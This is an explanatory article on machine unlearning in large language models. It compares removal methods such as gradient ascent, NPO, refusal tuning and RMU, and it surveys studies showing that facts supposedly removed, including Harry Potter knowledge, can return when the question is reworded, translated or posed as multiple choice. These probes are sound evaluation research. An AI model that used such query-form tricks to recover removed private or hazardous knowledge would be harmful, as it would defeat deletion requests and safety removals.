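# Whether facts removed from AI models return when the question changes form

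## What it means to remove a fact from a model, and how removal is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or facts. Most of the work concerns large language models, which learn from web-scale text and can then answer questions about the people, books and laboratory methods it mentions. Privacy law, copyright disputes and worry about dangerous knowledge have created demand for unlearning. Researchers usually test a removal by asking the changed model about the target fact and checking whether it still answers correctly.

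But a user can ask for the same fact in many ways, or query forms. Here are five for the fact that the novelist Stephen King was born in Maine. A user can ask directly ("In which US state was Stephen King born?"), reword the question ("Stephen King is a native of which state?"), or ask in Spanish ("¿En qué estado de EE.UU. nació Stephen King?"). The Spanish question is a test item in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). Another item in that paper identifies King through his novel *Carrie*, and a user can ask for his birthplace the same way: "In which state was the author of *Carrie* born?" With a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, the user can also upload a photograph of King and ask where this man was born.

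A deletion request covers all five because it concerns information about a person, not a particular sentence. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data when, for instance, they withdraw consent. A more realistic claimant than King, described in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), is a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. If the model withholds that person's birthplace in English but gives it in Spanish, they have not got what they asked for. Switching forms takes no skill. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) assumes an attacker who only types plain questions in various formats, and calls this attacker "very weak".

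The request does not cover the fact that King wrote *Carrie*, so a model that lost that fact would fail the fourth question for the wrong reason.

### The model that never saw the data

The full training data $D$ is divided into a forget set $F$, which is to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else and whose knowledge must survive. The original model is trained on all of $D$. The reference model is trained in the same way but on the retain set alone, so it has never seen the forget set. Researchers consider unlearning successful if it turns the original model into one that behaves like the reference model.

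In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose using the word "unlearning" only for this definition, and they give a strict and a relaxed version of it. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield slightly different models. Exact unlearning requires the procedure to produce the same distribution of models as retraining without $F$. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other, on a chosen measure of distance. That measure may compare the models' parameters or their behavior, and comparing behavior requires a set of prompts. A behavioral measure therefore depends on which query forms are chosen, because a model can be very close to the retrained model on direct English questions and far from it on Spanish ones.

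A model can sometimes answer the question correctly and still match the reference model. Many of King's novels take place in Maine, so a model that had never read where he was born might well guess Maine. A model that never gives that answer does not resemble the reference model.

In principle, one could retrain the model without the forget set, but a large model's training run covers trillions of words and word fragments, and nobody can repeat it for every request. For facts learned in pretraining, the long first phase on general web text, the text to leave out is also hard to find. In *RWKU*, a test of removal that uses 200 famous people, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) note that a model's memory of one fact may come from many places in the training data, and they compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. For King's birthplace, that would mean finding every biography,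 book jacket and quiz page that mentions it, in every language. The developers of most openly available models have not released the pretraining data, so outside researchers cannot search it.

There are two ways around this. One is to invent facts, teach them to a finished model in a short extra round of training (fine-tuning), and fine-tune a second copy without the facts in the forget set. The second copy is a true reference model and takes little compute to train. Maini and colleagues did this with fictitious authors, and Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built 103 fine-tuned models, each with its matching reference. This approach is somewhat less realistic, because a fact learned in a few passes over one small dataset may be stored differently from a fact that appeared thousands of times in pretraining. Results on invented facts therefore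 may not hold for pretrained ones.

The other way is to use real facts without a reference model. Jin and colleagues supply only the target's name, and the original model writes texts about that person to serve as the forget set. They supply no retain set, so *Learning What to Forget* (2026), which removes ten public figures at once, uses ten other public figures as a substitute.

### How the removal methods work

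The experiments on query form repeatedly use five methods. All five fine-tune the original model, but they differ in their loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and their training text. Below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being changed gives to $y$, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the same probability under the original model. Papers on preference optimization call the original model the "reference model", a term that means nearly the opposite here.

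**Gradient ascent (GA).** Ordinary training lowers $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent flips the sign and lowers

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set. The hope is to run the original learning backwards. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still counts it among the most widely adopted methods.

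Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Ordinary training pushes less on a correct word as its probability nears one, but gradient ascent pushes hardest when the probability is already near zero. Its loss also has no lower limit, so training keeps damaging the model after the fact has become improbable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as "catastrophic collapse", in which general ability falls toward zero and the model produces gibberish. Researchers therefore often add a second term that applies ordinary training to the retain set, a combination called gradient difference.

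Studies apply gradient ascent to different kinds of text. Ye and colleagues use continuous prose about the target, as in pretraining, so every word of the passage becomes less probable. Maini and colleagues use question-answer pairs and compute the loss only on the answer.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed this method to fit models to human preferences. Each training example holds a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, and the loss is

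$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the original. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger where the model still ranks $y_l$ above $y_w$. For unlearning, Ye and colleagues train on question-answer pairs, with a refusal as the preferred answer and the model's own correct answer as the dispreferred one.

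**Negative preference optimization (NPO).** A forget set supplies answers to avoid and no answers to prefer. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred answer from the DPO loss, which leaves

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of GA multiplied by a weight,

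$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{orig}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent (GA). With $\beta = 1$, $W$ drops to about 0.18 when the model gives the text a tenth of its original probability, so examples that the model no longer reproduces contribute less to further updates. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting (logistic regression), that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 and NPO turns into GA. Ye and colleagues train with NPO on running prose, while Zhang and colleagues use question-answer pairs.

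**Refusal tuning.** This is ordinary training on new answers. Researchers take the questions in the forget set, replace each true answer with a sentence such as "I don't know", and lower

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x)\right].$$

Maini and colleagues use about a hundred versions of the refusal and also train normally on the retain set. The loss has no term for the true answer, which becomes less probable after a given question only because the refusal becomes more probable. The method needs questions to refuse, so it always trains on question-answer pairs.

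**RMU**, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone and goes for the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They draw one random direction $u$, keep it fixed, and pick a layer. Writing $h_\theta(t)$ for that layer's activations on token $t$, the loss is

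$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2.$$

The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text toward the point $c\,u$, where $c$ is a scaling constant, which makes them hard for later layers to use. The second term, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the activations on other text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The forget set consisted of running prose and documents, with research papers from PubMed for biology and material from GitHub for security. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because they found that RMU worked better when the two sets differed clearly in content. RMU remains one of the most widely used methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

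The text used in training to remove a fact determines which question forms are held out, meaning that they played no part in the removal. After refusal tuning on direct questions, a fill-in-the-blank sentence is a held-out form. After gradient ascent on running prose, the direct question is held out, and a fill-in-the-blank sentence is close to the training text. The same question about King's birthplace therefore tests different things for different methods.

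### Measuring what is left

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. On the four-option biology questions that Li and colleagues wrote, the model Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after it. Guessing would score 25% on average. For free-form answers, researchers often use an overlap score instead, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's reply.

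Accuracy depends only on the model's top-ranked answer. If the correct answer, "Maine", falls from first place to a close second, accuracy drops from one to zero even though the model has hardly changed. Many studies therefore give the model the question followed by the correct answer and measure the probability it assigns to that answer. Ye and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Maini and colleagues, and later Skow and colleagues, also correct for length by taking the $n$-th root of this product for an answer of $n$ tokens. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores 0.66 by the first method and 0.9 by the second, so absolute scores from studies that use different methods are not directly comparable.

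With no reference model to hand, one can report the relative reduction from the original model, $(p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{unlearned}})/p_{\text{original}}$. With a reference model, Skow and colleagues compute residual access:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

$R$ is the share of the original model's advantage over the reference model that remains after removal. At $R = 1$ nothing has changed, and at $R = 0$ the model does as well on the question as one that never saw the data. Some results appear as the percentage removed, which is $1 - R$ expressed in percent.

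The numbers in the following table are invented. They follow one fact through four query forms after a single removal.

| Query form | Original | Reference | Unlearned | Relative reduction | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 96% | −0.10 |
| Reworded question | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Multiple choice, four options | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.50 |
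| Spanish question | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.75 |

For the Spanish question, $R = (0.40 - 0.10)/(0.50 - 0.10) = 0.75$, so three quarters of the advantage remains. In the multiple-choice row, the reference model gets 0.25 by guessing, so the largest meaningful relative reduction is 67%, and the method's 33% is half of that. This makes relative reduction hard to compare across question forms, but studies of real people have no reference model and have to use it anyway.

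The direct question has a negative $R$, which means the unlearned model gives the true answer a lower probability than a model that never encountered the fact. By the definition above, this overshoot is an error rather than more thorough removal. Either the unlearned model avoids an answer that the other model would sometimes guess, or the removal has damaged it more generally. Skow and colleagues report an average removal of 110.5%, or $R = -0.105$, for gradient difference on questions asked and answered in languages other than the one used for the removal. Negative values also distort averages, since an $R$ of −0.3 in one form and 0.3 in another give a mean of zero. Skow and colleagues report the maximum alongside the mean.

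$R$ is unreliable when the original model could barely answer a form of the question, because the denominator is then close to zero and small fluctuations change the result greatly. Reference models trained with different random seeds also differ a little, so values near zero are less exact than they look. When the questions are multiple choice, some researchers use the guessing rate in place of the missing reference. For the biology questions above, this gives $(31.2 - 25)/(63.7 - 25)$, or about 0.16. This is probably too high, because a model that had read general biology but none of the hazardous papers could still rule out some wrong options and beat 25%.

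A model that has stopped working and produces only gibberish would score well on all of these measures, because it would never state the removed birthplaces. The scores can therefore be interpreted only alongside the same measurement on the retain set.

### Suppression and removal

A low score on a question can result from removal or suppression. After removal, no one can recover more about the answer from the model than from the reference model. Under suppression, the model still holds the information, but some of its answers no longer contain it. Similarly, neither an employee who never knew a client's address nor one ordered to withhold it will tell a caller, but the second could let it slip if asked in a roundabout way.

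Whether a fact must be removed or only suppressed depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

A developer cannot tell from a method's name whether it removes a fact or suppresses it, and two surveys of the same literature disagree about gradient ascent (GA) and NPO. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention. They count GA and NPO as removal, because these reverse the training loss, and refusal tuning and RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify methods by what they guarantee. They describe GA and NPO as suppression of output probabilities, and RMU as obfuscation, meaning that it makes the model unreliable on the targeted inputs.

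The direct question cannot show whether a fact was removed or suppressed either, because both can bring its $R$ to zero. A held-out form can show that the fact remains. If the unlearned model answers the Spanish question about King much more accurately than the reference model does, it still contains the information, regardless of how it answers in English. Failure to answer is weaker evidence of removal. If the answer fails to appear in ten forms, removal becomes more likely, but an eleventh form may still bring it out.

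## The Harry Potter model tested with completions and with trivia questions

In an early case of this problem, two researchers at Microsoft tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model from Meta. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that this took about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's pretraining. The researchers released the changed model, which later papers call WHP, in October 2023 and invited others to look for remaining knowledge. Several groups did so within about half a year, so there are results for the same model on completions, trivia questions and other languages.

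### Breaking the link between Harry and Hogwarts

Gradient ascent (GA) did not give promising results on the novels, and Eldan and Russinovich explain why with two examples. In a passage where Harry introduces himself with the words "My name is", making "Harry" less probable mostly makes the model worse at handling introductions. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", making "Ron" less probable only makes the model more likely to answer "Hermione". They instead tried to estimate, for each token, what a model never trained on the books would have predicted, and wanted to train the model toward that prediction.

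The researchers relied mainly on a dictionary of names and expressions peculiar to the series, each paired with a generic replacement. OpenAI's GPT-4 compiled the entries from passages of the books. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. The researchers then swapped these terms into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. After "Harry Potter studies", the original model is likely to predict "magic", but with a generic name in place of "Harry Potter", it might well predict "art".

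They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books. Any token that this "reinforced" copy favors more strongly probably has something to do with Harry Potter, so they marked it down:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores, one for every possible next token. $v_{\text{translated}}$ comes from the original model given the text with generic names, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ comes from the reinforced copy given the real text. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a token's score drops only if the reinforced copy scores it higher than the original model does. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5 and used the token with the highest remaining score as the new label.

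The last step was ordinary fine-tuning on the real text, with the generic labels in place of the true next words. The input still mentioned Hermione and Ron, but the model learned to continue with "Jack" where the book has "Harry". The aim was to make the model forget the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", not the name. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 0.22 to almost zero. When asked who Harry Potter is, the changed model described a British actor, writer and director.

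The forget set consisted of the novels (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. During training, the model therefore mostly continued prose about Harry Potter.

### The Familiarity score

The main test also asked the model to continue prose. GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts, each based on a 300-word passage from the books. In one of the paper's sample prompts, Harry goes back to class and sees "his best friends". The original model continued with Ron and Hermione, and the changed model with Sarah and Emily. GPT-4 then graded each completion, and the average over all prompts is the Familiarity score. In the version of the score that later researchers spelled out, a name or detail unique to the books and absent from the prompt earns one point. A detail merely typical of the genre, such as a wizard where the prompt gave no hint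 of one, earns a fifth of a point. Lucky guesses and unrelated text earn nothing.

Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while general ability barely changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 57.7% to 55.7%. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. The changed model included Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series, and it still completed a sentence with the wizarding insult "Mudblood". They considered this Wikipedia-level knowledge that people can pick up without reading the novels. They also warned that a test based on completions could miss knowledge that other methods would reveal.

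*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, February 2024) repeated the test and measured a Familiarity of 0.09 for WHP, 77% below the original model. That is a large drop, though smaller than the roughly 98% in the first paper. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the two groups' scores differ and suggests that a slightly different grading model may be the cause.

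Lynch and colleagues suspected, however, that this score favored this method. A completion earns a full point only if it contains something specific to the books, and the training had taught the model to avoid such terms when continuing a passage about Harry Potter. A model could therefore lose nearly all its points by changing its vocabulary while retaining the facts. For example, "a dragon" correctly answers what guards the vaults at Gringotts, the wizards' bank, but it would earn at most a fifth of a point because dragons are common in fantasy.

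The score can also be too high, because the grading does not check whether a completion is true. One prompt in the first paper describes a textbook for Care of Magical Creatures that "was notorious for", and the original model continued with "being one of the most difficult and complex classes at Hogwarts". In the novels, the book is notorious for biting people. The completion is wrong and describes a class instead of a book, but under the grading rules the word "Hogwarts" should earn it a full point.

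Thaker and colleagues lowered Familiarity without any training by starting each prompt with a short instruction to answer as if the model had never known about the series. This halved the score of the original Llama-2-7B-chat, and GPT-4 with the same instruction scored lower than all the fine-tuned versions of Llama. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it must have suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The fine-tuned model's low score could also come from suppression.

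### The same model answering trivia

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) were the first to retest the model, in the same month it came out. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, they had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about Harry Potter and selected 103 on which a statistical measure of memorization had hardly changed between the original model and WHP. They sampled 20 answers to each question. On average, the answers to the selected questions contained 23% of the words in the reference answer, compared with 10% for the other questions.

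The figures are low, and the selection was meant to find failures. The individual answers are more informative. WHP correctly named Aragog, the giant spider that Hagrid befriends. It also answered that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, but placed the bank in a "Harry Roper" series by another author. It correctly explained the unlocking spell "Alohomora", but attributed it to a series called "Magic for Good". So in some cases the training had removed the association with Harry Potter, as intended, but not the fact itself.

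Lynch and colleagues compared WHP with the original model, which Shi and colleagues had not done. They used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions and asked them in two formats. In the short-answer format, the model answered freely and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was correct. WHP did better than the original model in this format. In the two-choice format, the model had to choose between the correct answer and a false one by replying A or B. WHP did worse than the original, but the gap was much smaller than on Familiarity. This held both for easy questions, with an implausible false answer, and for hard ones, with a false answer taken from the world of the books.

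| Test by Lynch and colleagues | What the model must produce | WHP compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | A continuation with details specific to the books | 77% lower |
| Short-answer trivia | The fact, in its own words | Somewhat better |
| Two-choice trivia | The letter A or B | Slightly worse |

Their explanation is that a model can pick A or B without writing any Potter-specific words, so training against those words has little effect. This fits the two-choice format well, but it cannot be the whole explanation because many short answers do require such words. The only correct answer to their question about the name of Harry's owl, for example, is "Hedwig". They also point to a difference in the task. The training had changed how the model continues stories and articles, and it largely left out quiz questions.

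The gap on two-choice questions could also be small because the original model scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, which would leave WHP little accuracy to lose. The probes in the same study help here because they do not depend on the model's replies. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Lynch and colleagues trained one for each layer of both models to identify which of the two options was correct. On the easy questions, probes on WHP were as accurate as probes on the original, and both were more accurate than the original model's own replies. On the hard questions, WHP's probes were somewhat worse, though still more accurate than those replies. A second kind of probe, trained without the correct answers, gave similar results on easy questions but varied a lot between layers, and on hard questions it was barely as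 accurate as the models' replies. The evidence that WHP kept the knowledge is therefore good for easy questions and weaker for hard ones, though a probe can succeed by using cues other than the fact itself.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities of true and false answers to questions about Harry Potter. The removal had made the true answers less probable, but they were still clearly more probable than the false ones.

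None of these studies had a reference model with no knowledge of Harry Potter, since Llama-2 had learned about the series in pretraining. It is therefore unclear how many trivia questions such a model would get right by guessing, for example, that dragons guard treasure. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) later provided such a reference model for a different kind of model, one built to keep its knowledge of Harry Potter in a component that developers can switch off. It reports that with the component off, the model's prediction loss matched that of a model retrained without the books. Prediction loss, again, measures how well a model continues text, not how well it answers questions.

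The removal also affected topics it was not meant to affect. Lynch and colleagues measured Familiarity with five neighboring topics and found that it had dropped for four, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. WHP had lost some ability to write about these four topics, but it could still answer quiz questions about the books.

### Other languages and other names

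Not every change of form brought the knowledge back. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the Familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian, and WHP still scored below the original model in both languages. They took this as a sign that the forgetting had carried over from English. But the original model's score dropped sharply in both languages, which left less room for a difference. They note that this limits the conclusion.

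Schwarzschild and colleagues came to the opposite view after asking WHP three questions in Russian. It correctly described Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape as characters in J. K. Rowling's novels. When asked the first question in English, it had described the British actor. The two findings are compatible because familiarity is an average over hundreds of story continuations, many of which call for obscure details, while the three questions concern the best-known facts of the series. Three correct answers, without a count of failures, show that some knowledge is accessible in Russian but not how much.

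*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2024) gives better evidence that removal can carry over to other forms of a question. It used the same Llama model, but the targets were 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 2,000 views a month, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The forget set was the person's Wikipedia page. The goal was also narrower, because the model had to forget only the facts about the person and keep everything else on the page, such as the fact that the town of Rantzau lies in Holstein.

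Liu and colleagues rebuilt the Harry Potter method with only its name-swapping part, so that the model learned to continue a text about Wattenbach as if it were about someone else. They left out the reinforced copy, but Eldan and Russinovich had found that most of the method's effect came from the dictionary. Liu and colleagues' own method improves on this version by averaging the predictions over 20 substitute names, telling the model explicitly to use what it knows about the substitute, and changing the substitute's name back to the target's in the predictions. They compared both methods with several others, including GA, NPO and a form of refusal tuning.

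Every test question was open-ended, and the original model could answer all of them in English. The efficacy score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a reply overlaps less with the true answer and when GPT-4 rates it as revealing less. For the language test, the methods removed facts about two people at a time. The alias test covered the nine people for whom Liu and colleagues could find another name, such as Pepe Batlle for the Uruguayan politician José Batlle y Ordóñez.

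| Method | English | Spanish | French | Usual name | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 88.3 | 87.0 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| NPO | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Refusal tuning | 84.2 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Harry Potter method, rebuilt | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 86.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 88.9 |

The largest drop in the table is about seven points, for GA in French, and GA's high scores mean little because it often produced gibberish. Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust to these changes. Except for refusal tuning, these methods trained on running prose, yet in English they scored well on direct questions, where WHP had failed to forget. The choice of targets probably explains part of this difference. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out celebrities, because facts about them appear in so many documents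 that removing them would damage the model. Wattenbach is therefore a much less widely documented target than Harry Potter.

The results for other languages and aliases are harder to interpret because the table has no row for the original model. Liu and colleagues checked that it could answer the questions in English with the usual name, but they do not report how well it did in Spanish or with an alias. If it often failed there, the methods' scores would count facts as removed that the model could not have given anyway. The result for the rebuilt Harry Potter method suggests that this happened with the aliases, because its score rises by 14 points when the question uses a name that seldom occurs in the training text. There is no obvious reason why removal would work better for such a name. More likely, the model did not always recognize the person, although with only nine people, chance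 may also play a part.

Spanish and French are also fairly mild changes. Both use the Latin alphabet, so a person's name usually looks the same as in English, and a method whose effect depends on the name could still work. Liu and colleagues did not test Russian, which writes names in a different alphabet.

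## The same facts about famous people asked in four formats

Liu and colleagues had removed facts about obscure people, and most of their methods held up when the question was in Spanish or used another name. Ye and colleagues (June 2025) instead chose 200 famous people and changed the format of the question. They found that removal works best on text similar to the text used to carry it out, and often fails when the same knowledge is expressed differently. They call this form-dependent bias. They measured it with a benchmark they built, ORT, which has four formats: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a request to spell out the answer character by character. ORT extends RWKU, an older benchmark whose results already showed a large gap between two of these formats.

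### Blanks and direct questions in RWKU

To build RWKU, Jin and colleagues took the 200 people with the most Wikipedia page views from a public ranking of famous people. GPT-4 wrote questions from each person's Wikipedia page. The researchers kept only those that Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, could answer, and then checked the format of each question by hand. This left 3,268 blanks, which are sentences from Wikipedia with a piece missing, such as "Stephen King was born in ___, Maine." It also left 2,879 direct questions, which rephrase the material, for example by asking which pseudonym King has used. The other 6,984 questions are "adversarial" and include multiple choice, other languages and role play.

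Another 11,379 questions cover neighboring facts that the removal should leave intact. After facts about King are removed, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

The table shows results for Llama 3 when the methods removed facts about one person at a time and trained all the model's weights. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The last row shows results from instructing the model in the prompt to behave as if it had forgotten the person, without any training.

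| Method | Target, direct | Target, blank | Neighbor, direct | Neighbor, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| GA | 31.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 84.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| DPO | 38.5 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 59.2 |
| Refusal tuning | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 | 86.9 |
| Instruction only | 1.9 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 65.0 |

Refusal tuning cut the score on direct questions by 82% but the score on fill-in-the-blank questions by only 15%. When done with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, it lowered the direct-question score from 76.4 to 49.6 and the fill-in-the-blank score by half a point, to 85.4.

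The neighbor columns show that, after refusal tuning, the model also lost almost half its score on direct questions about neighboring facts it was supposed to keep, but still completed most of the blanks about them. So whether it answered depended more on the format than on whether the fact was a target. It had apparently learned to refuse direct questions on subjects related to the person. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, rose slightly, so the refusals did not spread to all direct questions. However, the prompt for that test contained five or six answered examples, which may have encouraged the model to answer.

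The instruction in the last row, which can only suppress facts, produced the same kind of gap, with a 97% reduction on direct questions and a 70% reduction on fill-in-the-blank questions. It also harmed answers about neighbors more on direct questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones.

DPO lowered the target scores by similar amounts in the two formats, 50% and 46%. But it also lowered the neighbor scores by about 40% and halved the score on general trivia, so most of the apparent forgetting is general damage. The preferred text in this experiment was an invented biography of the target, and the model seems to have learned to make things up about other subjects too.

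The blanks do not cover the same facts as the direct questions, and some are easy to guess. One sample item reads "Stephen King is often referred to as the 'King of ___'", and in another the missing word after "American" is "author". A model with no knowledge of King would get some of these right. But NPO lowered the score on the same blanks to 33.4, so guessing can hardly explain a score of 72.7. A few of the adversarial questions are flawed. One question listed under King's name is who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, and the benchmark counts the correct answer, William Golding, as a failure to forget King.

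Refusal tuning also depends heavily on the model. On Phi-3, a smaller model from Microsoft, it changed almost nothing in either format.

Later methods have done better on RWKU but have not fully closed the gap. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces JensUn, which trains with a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. When JensUn removed ten people at once, accuracy was 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 6.1% on direct questions, and the model stayed usable. GA made the model unusable in the same test. With twenty people, JensUn's accuracy rose to 20.4% on blanks and 16.9% on direct questions. The gap narrowed mainly because the model answered more direct questions correctly.

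### What the two added formats show

ORT adds formats in which the correct reply looks different. To fill in a blank or answer a direct question, the model has to write "Maine". In a multiple-choice question it can reply with a letter, and in the spelling task it has to produce M, a, i, n and e one at a time. Ye and colleagues report the relative reduction in the probability of the correct answer instead of an overlap score.

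On Llama 3, refusal tuning lowered this probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on blanks and 6% on multiple choice. GA, which Ye and colleagues trained on running prose, lowered it by 49% on blanks but only 15% when the model had to spell out the answer. The two methods fail on different formats, which Ye and colleagues attribute to two different causes.

Refusal tuning ties the refusal to the format it was trained on. The training examples are all questions, and "Maine" becomes less probable only where a refusal becomes more probable. A sentence with a blank looks less like the training examples, so a refusal is less likely there, and a list of lettered options looks even less like them. Without a refusal, nothing in the training prevents the model from answering "Maine".

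GA and NPO lower the probability of particular tokens after particular text, such as "Maine" after "Stephen King was born in". The letters that spell Maine are different tokens, and the training never lowered their probability as an answer. The model can therefore keep the association between King and Maine and still spell out the answer. This also fits the RWKU results, where GA lowered the scores on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions by similar amounts (59% and 54%), because both require the same words.

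The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so when the correct answer becomes less likely, other replies must become more likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) finds that both GA and NPO at first raise the probability of replies that were already likely, many of which are rewordings of the removed answer. The paper calls this the squeezing effect. It persists under NPO but fades under GA once the updates have badly damaged the model.

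*ReLearn* (2025) describes something similar for single tokens. If the original model had several likely candidates for the next token, lowering the probability of the first may just make the second the most likely, as happened in an example with Llama 2 and NPO. The second candidate may also be sensitive. Google's Gemma model had put nearly all its probability on a single token, and the removal spread that probability over random tokens instead.

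This also affects the measurements. If a model used to say that King published as "Richard Bachman" and now says "under the name Bachman", the probability of the exact answer has fallen a lot even though the model still knows the fact. The 49% reduction for GA on blanks may therefore somewhat overstate how much the model forgot. RWKU's overlap score is less strict but has a related weakness. *Learning What to Forget* keeps it mainly for comparison with older papers and relies primarily on another AI model to judge the replies.

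In Ye and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, their second model, scores on the retain set fell along with scores on the targets, so some of the apparent forgetting was general damage to the model.

### Swapping the training and test questions

One objection to these comparisons is that some formats may be harder to affect, whatever the training text. For example, every removal might have little effect on multiple-choice answers, even one trained on multiple-choice questions. To check this, researchers can train on one set of questions and test on another, then swap the two.

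Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, ran this kind of test on scientific claims instead of facts about people. For computer science, they used 170 claims from 76 papers in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. An AI model wrote up to eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion-reason, which asks whether one statement explains another. They then divided the questions into two sets of 508 that cover the same claims. If a removal affects the claim itself, training on either set should lower the score on both.

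The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after gradient difference (GA with a retain term).

| Model | Trained on | Score on the trained set | Score on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
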